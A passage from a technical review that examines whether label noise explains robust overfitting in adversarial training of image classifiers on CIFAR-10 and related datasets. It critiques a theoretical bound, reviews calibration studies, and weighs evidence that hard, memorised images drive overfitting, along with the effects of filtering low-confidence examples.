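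A second problem is that the theorem defines its constants on the ball of radius ε around x, but the proof uses them all the way to x*, the nearest image whose label is certain. In the worked example, x* is at least 0.2 away from an image with p(x) = 0.8, and the bound is positive only for radii below 0.2, so x* lies outside the ball whenever the bound is positive. More generally, the bound can be positive with x* inside the ball only if σ_m is more than half of σ_M, that is, if the curvature is nearly the same in all directions.

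This is hard to believe for photographs, because many combinations of small changes to the background leave the label as certain as before. In those directions p is almost flat, so σ_m is close to zero, which makes the first term of the bound close to zero too.

The theorem is also of little use for the ℓ∞ norm, which most adversarial training uses. To convert the second term from the ℓ2 norm to the ℓ∞ norm, Dong and colleagues multiply it by √d, where d is the number of colour values. But the term contains the square of the perturbation's ℓ2 length, so the factor should be d, which for CIFAR-10 is 55 times as large. With the constants from the worked example, the bound would fall to zero at a radius of 0.0036 with √d and at 0.000065 with d, while the usual radius of 8/255 is 0.031. The constants are invented, so these radii have no meaning for real images, but they show how quickly the second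 term cancels the first when there are many dimensions. The main statement of the theorem omits the conversion factor.

The proof uses a different attack from the one used in training. PGD perturbs an example to increase the network's loss, and the directions that increase this loss may differ from those that reduce the true probability.

### What holds without these assumptions

A much simpler argument gives most of what the theorem was meant to provide. If an example has the assigned label y, a label drawn from the true distribution of the perturbed image differs from y with probability 1 − p(x′). This splits into two parts:

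1 − p(x′) = [1 − p(x)] + [p(x) − p(x′)]

The first part is the ambiguity of the clean image, and the second is the drop in the true probability of the assigned class. Dong and colleagues assume error-free annotation, so they count only the second part as noise from adversarial training. Whether or not the first part is counted, the noise is at least the average drop, apart from sampling error. This lower bound requires no assumption about curvature, certainty or the form of the attack.

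The radius limits how far p can drop. Since p changes by at most L per unit of distance, a perturbation of size ε adds at most Lε to the noise, and never more than p(x). With the constants above, a radius of 0.1 could add up to ten percentage points, while the theorem's lower bound was half a point. The actual increase within this range depends on the direction of the perturbation.

Confidence affects the two parts differently. Suppose a perturbation divides the odds of the assigned class by three, whatever they were before. If that class had a probability of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, its odds fall to 4 to 3, a probability of 57%.

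| True probability before | After | Drop in points | Total noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97.1% | 1.9 | 2.9% |
| 95% | 86.4% | 8.6 | 13.6% |
| 80% | 57.1% | 22.9 | 42.9% |
| 50% | 25.0% | 25.0 | 75.0% |
| 20% | 7.7% | 12.3 | 92.3% |

For clear images the drop is roughly proportional to 1 − p(x), as in the theorem. It levels off near p(x) = 50%, where the perturbation adds the most noise, and then shrinks because the assigned label's probability is already low and cannot fall much further. Total noise keeps rising as confidence falls, but in the last row 80 of the 92 points were there before the attack. When the true probability of an image's label is very low, most of the noise is therefore ordinary labelling error, and adversarial training makes it only slightly worse.

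A perturbation need not shrink the odds by the same factor for every image. A featureless grey square could have a 10% probability of belonging to each of ten classes, and a small perturbation would probably leave all ten probabilities unchanged. Confidence would then be low and label noise high, without any drop caused by the perturbation.

### From true probabilities to a trained network

All of this refers to true probabilities. The claim of Dong and colleagues that an adversarially trained network approximates them rests on a lemma, which bounds the total variation distance between the network's probabilities and the true ones:

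distance ≤ √( κMK ln(2/δ) / 2N ) + ((3/2 − 1/K) L_θ + L) ρε

K is the number of classes, L_θ is the steepness of the network's probabilities, and M is the covering number, which is the number of balls of radius ρε, with ρ at least 1, needed to cover all the training images. Increasing the factor κ, which is also at least 1, makes the result hold for a larger share of the images but weakens the bound.

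The idea behind the lemma is to estimate probabilities by counting. If a ball contains a hundred similar images, 80 labelled "cat" and 20 labelled "dog", then the true probability of "cat" near its centre is about 80%. A network whose output cannot change much within the ball has to assign nearly the same probability of "cat" to all hundred images, and the cross-entropy loss is lowest when that probability is close to 80%. The first term of the bound is the error from counting too few images, and the second covers differences within a ball.

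On CIFAR-10, the balls contain far too few images. Measurements by Yang and colleagues show that training images with different labels stay at least 38 units apart in some colour value even after both are perturbed, while a ball of radius 8/255 spans only 16 units. No such ball can contain two different labels, so counting always gives 100% for one class, however ambiguous the images are. Most balls probably contain a single image, so M is almost as large as N. The first term is then about 4.3 even at κ = 1, which makes the bound vacuous because total variation distance never exceeds 1. Reducing the term to 0.1 would require an average of about 1,800 images per ball, or 27 balls for the entire dataset. Balls that large would cover very different images, and the second term would become very large.

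The proof of the lemma also assumes that the labels in each ball follow the true distribution of the images there. Dong and colleagues argue in the rest of their paper that this is false for perturbed images with inherited labels. A network that learns from inherited labels will approximate the distribution of those labels, so the mismatch they want to measure also becomes an error in the network they use to measure it.

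With the lemma in place, their second theorem replaces the true probabilities by the network's. The true distribution must move at least as far as the network's prediction does, minus the network's error on the clean image and minus its error on the perturbed one:

label noise ≥ (ε/2)(1 − q_θ) σ_m/L_θ − (ε²/4) σ_M − 2ρε((3/2 − 1/K) L_θ + L) − ξ √( ln(2/δ) / 2N )

Here q_θ is the network's average confidence in the assigned labels, σ_m and σ_M now describe the curvature of the network's output, and ξ = 1 + √(4κMK) contains the covering number.

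This bound can never be positive. The first two terms together are a lower estimate of half the drop in the network's confidence. A network of steepness L_θ can lose at most L_θε of confidence over a distance of ε, so these terms add up to at most 0.5 L_θε. With ten classes, the third term, which allows for the network's error, subtracts at least 2.8 L_θε, more than five times as much, for any constants that satisfy the theorem's assumptions. A smaller flaw is that the proof again relies on a nearest point of complete certainty, although a network that computes probabilities in the usual way never assigns a probability of exactly 1.

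The theorem gives no reason to trust a network's confidence as an estimate of the true probability, although this does not show that the estimate is bad. Dong and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem in their discussion of limitations, where they warn that the approximation may be inaccurate without careful regularisation, and that the available corrections improve it for the training set as a whole but not for individual examples.

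Their experiments still rely on it. To estimate data quality on CIFAR-10, they trained a PreActResNet-18 with PGD ten times from different random starting weights, kept the most robust checkpoint of each run, and averaged these checkpoints' confidence in the assigned label of each clean training image. They avoided ordinary networks because these fit almost every training image with near-total confidence, which makes it hard to distinguish one image from another. The average confidence of robust networks is a sensible way to rank images, but its absolute level depends on the networks as well as the images.

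### Calibration of robust networks

In this literature, confidence usually means the probability a classifier assigns to the class it predicts. A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. To compute the expected calibration error, researchers sort the predictions into bins by confidence, take the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average these differences.

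*RobustBench* found that most networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness on CIFAR-10 are underconfident on clean images. Their calibration error averaged 21%, compared with 4% for an ordinary network. For example, a network with 85% accuracy and 64% average confidence would have an error of this size. Anyone who read its confidence as a true probability would conclude that 36% of the labels were doubtful, even though the network misclassifies only 15% of the images.

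One network had a calibration error of 70%. Its design normalises the internal features and weights, which keeps its probabilities low for every picture. Using it to estimate data quality would suggest that most CIFAR-10 labels are wrong. Temperature scaling, which divides the class scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities, removes much of the error. For most of the robust networks, the best constant was below 1, which sharpens the probabilities. Some error remained, however, and because temperature scaling uses the same constant for every image, it can't distinguish an ambiguous picture from one that the network merely finds difficult. Networks trained for ℓ2 robustness did not have the same problem, and some were better calibrated than the ordinary network.

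*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compared 71 robust networks from the leaderboard with normally trained networks of the same architecture, on clean images, under PGD and under Square Attack. The table gives the average calibration error on CIFAR-10.

| Networks | Clean | PGD | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 19% | 27% | 21% |
| Ordinary | 67% | 68% | 66% |

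The clean figure for robust networks agrees well with *RobustBench*, but the one for ordinary networks does not. It is also implausible, because a network with 95% accuracy and nearly 100% confidence has a calibration error of about 5%. The three values in that row hardly vary although accuracy under PGD collapses, so they may reflect the average confidence in wrong answers instead. Grabinski and colleagues caution that the measure is hard to interpret for networks with less than 50% accuracy, which rules out most comparisons under attack. They conclude that robust networks are consistently less overconfident but not better calibrated in general.

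Confidence can help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, but this depends on the network. In the same study, robust networks were on average more confident in correct predictions than in incorrect ones, even on images perturbed with PGD, whereas ordinary networks were more confident when fooled. However, *FrequencyLowCut Pooling* (2022), which proposes a different way of shrinking images inside a network, reports that some leading robust models were less confident in their correct answers on clean images than in their wrong answers on attacked ones. For such a model, a confidence threshold would tend to discard correct answers before wrong ones.

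A network's confidence estimates may be least reliable for the images closest to a decision boundary. *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness* (2020) measured the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that changes a network's prediction on each image and compared it with calibration. Grabinski and colleagues summarise the result as showing that networks without adversarial training are badly calibrated on images that are easy to attack. These are likely to include many of the ambiguous images for which an accurate estimate matters most.

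### Confidence across radii

Few experiments vary the radius, and none isolates its effect on the true label. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) trained networks with a range of radii and tested them on CIFAR-10 images with corruptions such as blur. Calibration error fell as the training radius grew, in both the ℓ∞ and the ℓ2 norm. If a larger training radius lowers confidence on all images, that would explain both this result and the large calibration errors on clean images. Ordinary networks tend to be overconfident on corrupted images, so lowering confidence improves calibration there, whereas on clean images it makes the networks underconfident.

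*Calibration Attacks* (2024) instead varies the attack radius, from 0.005 to 0.25 on a colour scale from 0 to 1. The attacks target a network's confidence rather than its prediction. Averaged over three models, most of them caused strong miscalibration at the smallest radii, where the attack that lowers confidence was already close to its full effect. A radius of 0.005 is little more than one unit out of 255, which can hardly change what a picture shows. Confidence can therefore collapse while the true label distribution stays the same, so it would be a mistake to treat the loss of confidence as label noise. A robust network should be less sensitive, but how much less would have to be measured separately.

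*Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) defines the worst-case calibration error as the largest that an attacker can produce by moving each image by at most a given ℓ2 distance. This error never decreases as the radius grows. Like the other measures, it relies on the disputed assumption that the original label is still correct for the perturbed image. Suppose that an attack makes a set of clear cat pictures ambiguous, so that "cat" now has a true probability of 80%, and a network gives exactly 80%. Its probabilities are perfect, but it appears underconfident by 20 points because both its prediction and the inherited label are always "cat".

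*Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (Wu, Wang and Chen, 2023) examines attacked images most directly. Wu and colleagues compared the entropy (spread) of output probabilities in an ordinary and a robust ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, before and after ten steps of PGD. The ordinary network had low entropy on both clean and perturbed images. The robust network had high entropy on both, and higher still on images it misclassified. Attacks changed the robust network's output only slightly, even when they succeeded, presumably because its leading classes already had similar probabilities. Wu and colleagues describe robust networks as well calibrated, but their evidence is histograms at a single attack setting, and they report no calibration error.

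The small change in output complicates the label-noise account. If a robust network's probabilities are close to the true ones, as Dong and colleagues' argument requires, then the perturbation adds little noise, and most of the uncertainty was already in the clean images. If the network's output barely responds to real changes, as happened with altered digits on MNIST, the perturbation may add much more noise, but we cannot tell how much from the network's confidence.

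## Does label noise explain robust overfitting?

Label noise may contribute to robust overfitting, but the evidence suggests that the main cause is images so hard to classify under attack that the network can only memorise them. Dong and colleagues proposed label noise as the explanation, and in their experiments overfitting grows and shrinks as their theory predicts. However, these experiments measure overfitting, not the number of wrong labels, and several other explanations predict the same results. In the most informative test, Lee and Chung (2026, *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*) gave random labels to the training images that networks consistently failed to learn, and robust test accuracy followed the same course as with the original labels.

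### Experiments in favour of label noise

If wrong labels cause the overfitting, ordinary training on the same images and labels should overfit too. Dong and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a WRN-28-5, a wide residual network with 28 layers and about nine million weights. They used an adversarially trained classifier to perturb each training image once, then trained a new network on these fixed images without further attacks. The network overfitted strongly when the perturbation radius was 16/255, twice the usual size, but did not overfit at all when trained on unperturbed images.

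As a control, they added random Gaussian noise to the images instead, assuming that it leaves the true label unchanged. They made the noise very large (80/255) so that the test error would be comparable to that of the adversarial set. The network did not overfit, so a large perturbation is not enough to cause overfitting.

But the comparison does not isolate the effect of the labels. Unlike random noise, an adversarial perturbation adds features that a network associates with other classes. A network that trains on the fixed adversarial set may learn to connect faint dog features with the label "cat". That would mislead it on test images even if "cat" was the right label for the training images and no person could see the dog features in them.

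Another problem is that the control may itself contain label noise. Random noise of 80/255 probably makes a 32-by-32-pixel photograph harder to recognise, and under the definition of Dong and colleagues, a more ambiguous image with an unchanged label counts as label noise. If so, the control shows label noise without overfitting. People's labels for both sets of images would settle this, but Dong and colleagues did not collect any.

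They then returned to adversarial training and varied the two quantities in their theorem. The network overfitted less with a smaller radius. With the radius fixed at 8/255, it also overfitted less on subsets of images for which an ensemble of robust networks had high confidence.

The fixed-set and radius experiments used only 5,000 of the 50,000 training images to save computing time, and they used no weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. A network with nine million weights can easily memorise 5,000 images, so the size of these effects may not carry over to normal training. The direction of the radius effect does carry over. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) compared radii of 2, 4, 6 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and also found stronger overfitting at larger radii.

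The confidence experiment is harder to interpret because selecting high-confidence images removes difficult images along with doubtful labels. If difficult images rather than wrong labels caused overfitting, training on the remaining images should still reduce it.

Dong and colleagues built a dataset that could have been used to separate the two. They blended each CIFAR-10 image with one from another class in a known ratio and kept the first image's label, so the true label distribution and the amount of label noise are known, at least approximately. But they used the dataset to study how to correct labels, and did not report whether overfitting increases with the known noise.

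### A second fall in robust error

Dong and colleagues also base an argument on very long training runs. In ordinary deep learning, test error sometimes falls, rises and then falls again as training continues, a pattern known as epoch-wise double descent. Producing this pattern in ordinary training often requires considerable label noise, so finding it in adversarial training would suggest that label noise is present there too.

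Dong and colleagues trained networks of several sizes on CIFAR-10 with a constant learning rate, for much longer than the usual 200 epochs or so. The robust test error of the WRN-28-5 began to fall again after about 1,000 epochs. A medium-sized network only overfitted, and the error of a small one fell throughout. Rice and colleagues had treated robust overfitting and double descent as separate phenomena. Dong and colleagues concluded that robust overfitting is the early part of double descent, and that researchers had missed the rest because they stopped training too soon.

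The second fall also occurred with other architectures and with two schedules that change the learning rate gradually. It did not appear within 1,000 epochs when the learning rate dropped in steps, as in most experiments on robust overfitting. Dong and colleagues suspect that the very small learning rate late in such a run delays the fall.

This is weak evidence for wrong labels in particular. A mislabelled image is hard to fit, but so is a correctly labelled image with few features that survive an attack. A network that fits either kind late in training could show the same rise and fall.

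### Difficult images and memorisation

A network memorises an image when it fits the label using details found only in that image, which do not help with other images. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2022), Yinpeng Dong and colleagues, a different group from the one that proposed the label-noise theory, showed that networks can memorise adversarial examples even when the labels are random. They attribute robust overfitting to memorising one-hot labels, which give all the probability to one class.

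In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trace the memorisation to hard examples. They measure difficulty by how often networks misclassify an image during training. To explain why attacks make hard examples even harder, they start with a two-class linear classifier. An image's margin in this classifier is how far it lies on the correct side of the decision boundary.

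How strongly an image affects the weight updates depends on 1 − σ(m), where m is the margin and σ is the logistic function, which converts the margin into a confidence. Suppose a hard image has a margin of 0.5 and an easy one has a margin of 4, and an attack reduces both margins by 0.4.

| Image | Margin before and after | 1 − σ(m) before | 1 − σ(m) after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.5 → 0.1 | 0.378 | 0.475 | 0.097 |
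| Easy | 4.0 → 3.6 | 0.018 | 0.027 | 0.009 |

The same perturbation increases this factor about eleven times as much for the hard image, and a larger radius widens the gap. The argument doesn't depend on the true label, so it applies even if both images are clear to a person and correctly labelled.

Experiments on CIFAR-10 are consistent with this. Lee and colleagues trained networks at radii of 0, 2, 4 and 8/255 and compared the 10,000 hardest training images with the 10,000 easiest. The average error rose considerably with the radius on the hard images but stayed low on the easy ones.

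The timing also fits. When the learning rate dropped at epoch 100, robust accuracy began to rise on the hard training images and fall rapidly on the test set. Both changes were stronger at larger radii. Accuracy on the easy training images hardly changed, so the network was mainly fitting hard images while its test performance declined. In ordinary training, test accuracy fell only slightly after the same point.

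To check whether the network had memorised the hard images, Lee and colleagues excluded the 5,000 hardest from adversarial training and tested the network on them. Robust accuracy was 0%, compared with up to 100% for a network that had trained on them. A network that had never seen the 5,000 easiest images still classified many of them correctly under attack. Some of this difference follows from the definition of hard images as those that networks usually get wrong. But the 0% accuracy does show that nothing the network learned from the other 45,000 images helped it classify the hardest ones under attack.

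Hard images are not necessarily mislabelled. Lee and colleagues also trained networks on nothing but the 10,000 hardest or the 10,000 easiest images.

| Training images | Ordinary training, clean accuracy | Adversarial training, clean accuracy | Adversarial training, robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 easiest | 78.46% | 61.63% | 39.56% |
| 10,000 hardest | 77.60% | 19.92% | 8.68% |

A network could not reach 77.60% on the test set if most of its training labels were wrong, so the labels of the hardest images must be largely correct before the attack. Under adversarial training, the same images and labels produced robust accuracy below the 10% expected from guessing. The perturbation therefore makes these images useless for training. It might change what they show, as the label-noise explanation requires, or remove the only features the network could use.

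### What happens when the labels are random

Lee and Chung came closest to separating these possibilities. They trained 60 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, using six methods with ten random starting points each, and used each network from the epoch with its highest robust test accuracy. They then attacked the training images with ten-step PGD. They called an image robustly unlearnable if all 60 networks misclassified it and learnable if all 60 classified it correctly. At the usual radius, 5,217 of the 50,000 images were unlearnable.

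In their main test, they shuffled the labels of the unlearnable images, left all other labels as they were, and trained a ResNet-18 with standard PGD adversarial training. By the end, the network had fitted the random labels with nearly 100% robust training accuracy. Robust test accuracy peaked and declined just as it had with the original labels.

With ten classes, a random label is wrong about nine times in ten, so the shuffling gave the training set roughly 4,700 wrong labels, more than 9% of the total. This had no visible effect on robust test accuracy. If the number of wrong labels determined how strongly a network overfits, adding so many should have made the overfitting worse.

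A general insensitivity to wrong labels doesn't explain the result. When Lee and Chung instead shuffled the labels of an equal number of learnable images, robust test accuracy fell sharply. Part of that drop may come from losing correct examples rather than adding wrong ones, but probably not much. In the experiments of Lee and colleagues, leaving out almost twice as many easy images lowered accuracy by only about two points.

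Lee and colleagues ran a similar test with a different measure of difficulty. When they gave random labels to the 5,000 hardest images, robust test accuracy again resembled that of normal adversarial training, but clean accuracy fell. Because two research groups found similar robust accuracy with different selection methods, the main result is less likely to depend on how Lee and Chung chose their images.

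The label-noise explanation could still hold if perturbation had already made the original labels as bad as random ones, since shuffling could not then make them worse. This seems unlikely, because the fall in clean accuracy suggests that the original labels contained useful information. In the study by Bartoldson and colleagues, people also gave most of the attacked images their original label, but those were test images, so the comparison is indirect. Showing people the attacked versions of the 5,217 unlearnable training images would be a better check.

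The test is therefore strong evidence against the view that label changes cause most robust overfitting. It is weaker evidence against the more modest claim that perturbation makes images ambiguous and the inherited label too certain. If an attacked image has a 60% probability of showing a cat, a training target of 100% "cat" is too confident, and so is a target of 100% "truck". The network has to memorise details of the image to fit either target. The test cannot show whether the image is ambiguous to everyone or only to a network that cannot make out the cat.

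Wrong labels did great damage on images the network could learn from, so the test does not show that they are harmless in general. The deceptive images that Bartoldson and colleagues found may be more like these learnable images than like unlearnable ones, because they contain clear features that contradict their labels. If PGD produces many of them during training, they could do disproportionate harm, but researchers have not counted them.

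Replacing one one-hot label with another should therefore do little for unlearnable images, even if the new label is correct. Removing these images, giving them less weight, perturbing them less or training for less confident predictions on them all relax the requirement that leads to memorisation.

### Which images are unlearnable?

The number of unlearnable images depends heavily on the radius. Lee and Chung repeated the procedure at five radii with a ResNet-18, using the same radius for training and the attack.

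| Radius | Unlearnable images | Share of training set | Learnable images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 38 | 0.1% | 36,654 |
| 4/255 | 642 | 1.3% | 31,025 |
| 6/255 | 2,518 | 5.0% | 26,242 |
| 8/255 | 5,217 | 10.4% | 21,899 |
| 10/255 | 7,865 | 15.7% | 18,357 |

At a radius of 2/255, almost every image can be classified robustly by at least one network. This could explain why overfitting is weak at small radii, since the network has to memorise very few images to fit them. But label noise also grows with the radius, so the relationship between radius and overfitting does not show which explanation is right.

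The number also depends on the network. At 8/255, it was 8,979 for MobileNet-V2, a small network, 1,697 for a WRN-28-10, and 1,559 for a WRN-34-10. Lee and Chung conclude that the images are not corrupt and that small networks cannot represent the images' features.

This is plausible, because whether a label is right does not depend on which network classifies the image. But the comparison uses images the networks had trained on, and a larger network may have memorised more of them by the time its test accuracy peaked. The attacks also differ between networks, so the large and small networks did not classify the same perturbed images. Testing the large networks on images left out of their training would show whether they had learned the features rather than memorised the images.

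Lee and Chung also found unlearnable images in other datasets, including 25,391 of the 100,000 training images in Tiny-ImageNet. For CIFAR-100, they report 6,867 with a ResNet-18. Their WRN-34-10 counts of learnable and unlearnable images in CIFAR-100 are identical to those for CIFAR-10, which is probably a copying error.

To test whether these images cause overfitting, Lee and Chung built training sets from learnable CIFAR-10 images and replaced up to 20% of them with unlearnable ones, keeping every image's original label. The gap between robust training and test accuracy widened as the share of unlearnable images increased. This is stronger evidence than the timing of the learning curves, because Lee and Chung controlled the share directly.

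They also looked at the test images that a ResNet-18 classified correctly under attack at its best checkpoint but not at its last. These made up 10.2% of the test set, while another 3.3% changed in the opposite direction. On the first group, the final network still had more than 95% clean accuracy, but its accuracy under attack fell towards zero as the attack radius grew to 8/255. Overfitting had moved the decision boundary closer to these images, which explains how clean accuracy can hold steady or even rise while robust accuracy falls.

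### Overfitting when every label is correct

Lee and Chung describe the mechanism in a mathematical model with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Every image consists of several patches, one containing a feature of the class and the others containing random noise. In learnable images the feature is u, and in unlearnable images it is v, which the network cannot respond to. Both features indicate the class correctly, so the model contains no label noise.

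The network first learns u. As its output f on a learnable image grows, that image has less influence on the weights. The strength of this influence is 1/(1 + exp(y f)), which is only 0.007 at y f = 5. An unlearnable image gives an output near zero because the network cannot detect v, so its influence remains about 0.5, roughly 75 times as strong. The network can reduce the loss on this image only by using its noise patches, so it gradually memorises them.

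An attacker can exploit the memorised noise by adding a little of the same pattern to a new image. This can outweigh u, even though the network has learned u well. Lee and Chung prove that, under their assumptions, the robust error on new learnable images approaches zero if the training set contains no unlearnable images. If it contains even a small number, the error stays at about one half or more, which is no better than chance.

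These results show that unlearnable images could cause robust overfitting without any wrong labels. They do not prove that this happens in real networks, because Lee and Chung assume that the network cannot detect v. Their training attack can also change only the patch with the real feature, while the test-time attack can change every patch, so the network is never trained against the kind of attack that defeats it. Real PGD training does not have this mismatch, so the memorised patterns may do less damage there.

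Donhauser, Țifrea and colleagues (2021) reached a similar conclusion with linear models in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*. They proved that penalizing large weights to avoid interpolation (fitting every training example perfectly) can improve robustness even if all labels are correct. Robust overfitting therefore doesn't require label noise, although noise could still make it worse.

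### Features that several classes share

Wei and colleagues suggest that as the network overfits, it loses features shared by more than one class. Wheels, for example, don't distinguish automobiles from trucks, but they do rule out a horse or a frog, which helps when an attack has obscured other parts of the picture.

Wei and colleagues measured how much a network relies on shared features by calculating how much each feature in the last layer contributes to the score of the correct class on attacked test images. They averaged these contributions for each class and compared the averages for every pair of classes. If the contributions to "automobile" and "truck" are similar, the network is using many of the same features for both.

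In a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the total similarity rose until epoch 108, when robust test accuracy was highest, and had clearly fallen by epoch 200. The fall was larger in networks trained at a larger radius. In some examples, the best checkpoint relied on the whole car, including its wheels, while the last one relied mainly on the curved roof and no longer classified the car correctly under attack.

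Wei and colleagues attribute the change to one-hot labels. For example, wheels might lead the network to give 85% to "automobile" and 15% to "truck" for a picture of a car, which results in a loss of 0.16. Early in training, when the loss is much larger, wheels help to reduce it. Later, because the one-hot label assigns 100% to "automobile", the network can lower its training loss further by removing the remaining 15% from "truck". It can do so by relying on features that only cars have, or on details of individual pictures, but this makes it less robust on new images.

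The measurements show that the loss of shared features and the loss of robustness occur together, but they don't show whether one causes the other. Memorisation could cause both. The explanation is still useful because it shows why soft labels might reduce overfitting even when the original label is correct. A car with wheels is not a truck, but a label that gives "truck" some probability lets the network keep using the wheels. Wei and colleagues found almost no loss of shared features when they trained with soft labels from another network. The success of soft labels is therefore not in itself evidence that the original labels were noisy.

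### Why random label flips can help

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021) found in *NoiLIn* that deliberately adding label noise can reduce robust overfitting. This is the opposite of what we would expect if label noise causes robust overfitting. Their method gives wrong labels to a random selection of training images, draws a new selection every epoch and increases the share of wrong labels when robust overfitting sets in.

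The apparent contradiction disappears if we distinguish fresh flips from fixed ones. Suppose that each label has a 10% chance of changing in every epoch, with all nine other classes equally likely. Over 200 epochs, an image appears about 180 times with its original label and about 20 times with some other label, but only two or three times with any particular wrong one. The network cannot satisfy all these labels by memorising the image. For a given perturbed image, the average loss is

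−0.9 log p(y) − (0.1/9) Σ log p(k), summed over the nine other classes k.

With fresh flips, the average loss equals the cross-entropy loss for a soft label with 90% on the original class and 1.1% on each of the others. This loss is lowest when the network's confidence in the original class is 0.9, so fresh flips discourage extreme confidence much as label smoothing does. Unlike a soft label, they also make individual weight updates more erratic.

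With fixed noise, 10% of the images have the same wrong label in every epoch. The loss on each of these images is lowest when the network assigns 100% probability to the wrong class, which it can do by memorising the image. The unlearnable images with shuffled labels in Lee and Chung's experiment also had fixed wrong labels, and the network memorised them.

Normal adversarial training also keeps the labels fixed, even though the perturbations change every epoch. The benefit of fresh flips is therefore compatible with both memorisation and the weaker sense of label noise, in which the inherited label is too certain. The only idea it is hard to reconcile with is that robustness depends solely on how many labels are wrong at any one time.

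### Annotation errors in the dataset

Annotator mistakes are a separate problem. If an annotator labels a clear picture of a deer "horse", reducing the perturbation radius, even to zero, does not correct the label.

In *Understanding the Interaction of Adversarial Training with Noisy Labels*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that wrong labels do less harm in adversarial training than in ordinary training. They attribute this to the smoothing effect of adversarial training. To fit a deer mislabelled as a horse, the network has to predict "horse" for the image and every perturbed version of it within the radius, which conflicts more with what it learns from other deer.

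The protection has limits. Lee and Chung's network eventually fitted nearly all the random labels on unlearnable images, and it became much less robust when the random labels were on learnable images. A real annotation error on a clear picture is more like the second case, so even a few such errors may be worth correcting.

Zhu and colleagues also found that a training image is likely to be mislabelled if PGD can change the model's prediction for it in only one or very few steps. But PGD also quickly changes predictions for hard images with correct labels, so the number of steps cannot identify annotation errors with certainty.

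The unlearnable set in CIFAR-10 probably also contains some annotation errors, because a good network will keep predicting "deer" for a mislabelled deer, and each prediction will be counted as wrong. The random-label test would not reveal these errors. If 200 of the 5,217 labels were wrong from the start, shuffling would replace most of them with other wrong labels, and the effect of those 200 on the whole network's robust accuracy would be too small to see.

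## Does removing low-confidence examples raise robust accuracy?

Removing low-confidence examples raises robust accuracy a little, usually by about a percentage point or less at the standard radius of 8/255, and nearly always lowers clean accuracy. The experiments that showed this removed clean images before training or partway through it. Most chose the images by how often networks misclassified them, which is related to confidence but not the same. Apparently nobody has tested the filter that the label-noise theory suggests most directly, which would drop individual adversarial examples when the perturbation has made their labels doubtful.

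### Three ways to filter

Most of the evidence concerns filtering the original dataset. Researchers first train one or more networks adversarially and score every training image. They then remove the lowest-scoring images and train on the rest. Removing an image also excludes every perturbed version of it from this later training.

A filter can also work on the adversarial examples themselves during training. After PGD perturbs an image, a model estimates the probability that the assigned label is still correct. If this confidence falls below a threshold, the algorithm skips the example in that weight update. The image returns in the next epoch with a new perturbation and may pass. This would suit label noise well, because a clear picture of a cat that one attack spoils would be skipped only once.

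It is difficult to choose which network's confidence to use for filtering. PGD lowers the current network's confidence by design, so a filter based on that confidence would discard the most successful attacks, which adversarial training is supposed to learn from. At the start of training, a network gives each of ten classes a probability of about 10%, so a threshold of 20% would reject almost every example and prevent the network from learning. Using a separate network that is already robust would avoid this problem, although its confidence is an imperfect guide to the true label.

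Researchers who add collected or generated images to a dataset can keep all the original images and only the new ones that a classifier labels with high confidence.

### A survey's claim about three datasets

Xiong and colleagues write, as if the filter had been tested, that removing low-confidence adversarial examples generated with a large radius gives higher robust accuracy than standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the "Tiny Images Dataset". They probably mean Tiny-ImageNet. Tiny Images is a different collection, with 80 million pictures, and is the source of both CIFAR datasets.

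The survey credits the result to *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, the paper behind the noise bounds discussed above. But the remedy in that paper keeps every adversarial example and changes its label. The paper ranks images by confidence only to study overfitting. If the survey is referring to that paper's main results, they are evidence for relabelling, not filtering.

The same three researchers tested removal on the same three datasets in a separate paper, *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training* (Dong, Liu and Shang, 2021). They removed clean images before training, so this is not the filter that the survey describes either. The survey may have conflated the two papers. The researchers used removal to find out how hard images affect adversarial training. They advise against using it as a defence and warn that it lowers clean accuracy.

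### Removing the images that networks rarely learn

Dong and colleagues scored each image by its learning stability, the share of training epochs in which the network classifies the perturbed image correctly:

s(x) = (number of epochs t in which f_t(x + δ) = y) / T

Here f_t is the network at epoch t, y is the assigned label and T is the number of epochs. If a network trains for 160 epochs and fits an image only in the last 40, the image's score is 40/160 = 0.25. A network fits almost every image if it trains long enough, so the absolute score depends on the length of training. The ranking of the images is more stable, and it agreed well across random starting weights, training methods and network architectures.

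Dong and colleagues produced their final CIFAR-10 ranking by averaging the ranks from ten training runs of a PreActResNet-18. Images with low learning stability also tended to have low confidence, estimated from the same runs. They preferred learning stability because it ranked images more consistently across training set-ups than confidence did.

They then removed more and more of the lowest-ranked images and trained a network from scratch each time. As a control, they removed the same number of images at random. This control is essential because adversarial training needs a lot of data, and a smaller training set would normally make a network less robust.

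Removing images at random lowered robust accuracy quickly, but removing the lowest-ranked images did not. With PGD training, Dong and colleagues could leave out 40% of CIFAR-10, 60% of CIFAR-100 or 50% of Tiny-ImageNet and lose less than one point of accuracy under AutoAttack. For CIFAR-100, 20,000 images, or about 200 per class, gave nearly the same robust accuracy as 50,000. The removed images therefore contributed very little to robustness, at least for a small network.

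Showing that removal does little harm falls well short of showing that it helps. Improvements over the full training set were small, as the results for removing 20% of CIFAR-10 show. All robust accuracies in the table were measured with AutoAttack at 8/255, including those for networks trained at 12/255.

| Training method | Training radius | Clean, all images | Clean, 20% removed | Robust, all images | Robust, 20% removed |
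|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8/255 | 83.92% | 82.26% | 48.12% | 48.24% |
| PGD | 12/255 | 76.08% | 77.85% | 48.95% | 49.22% |
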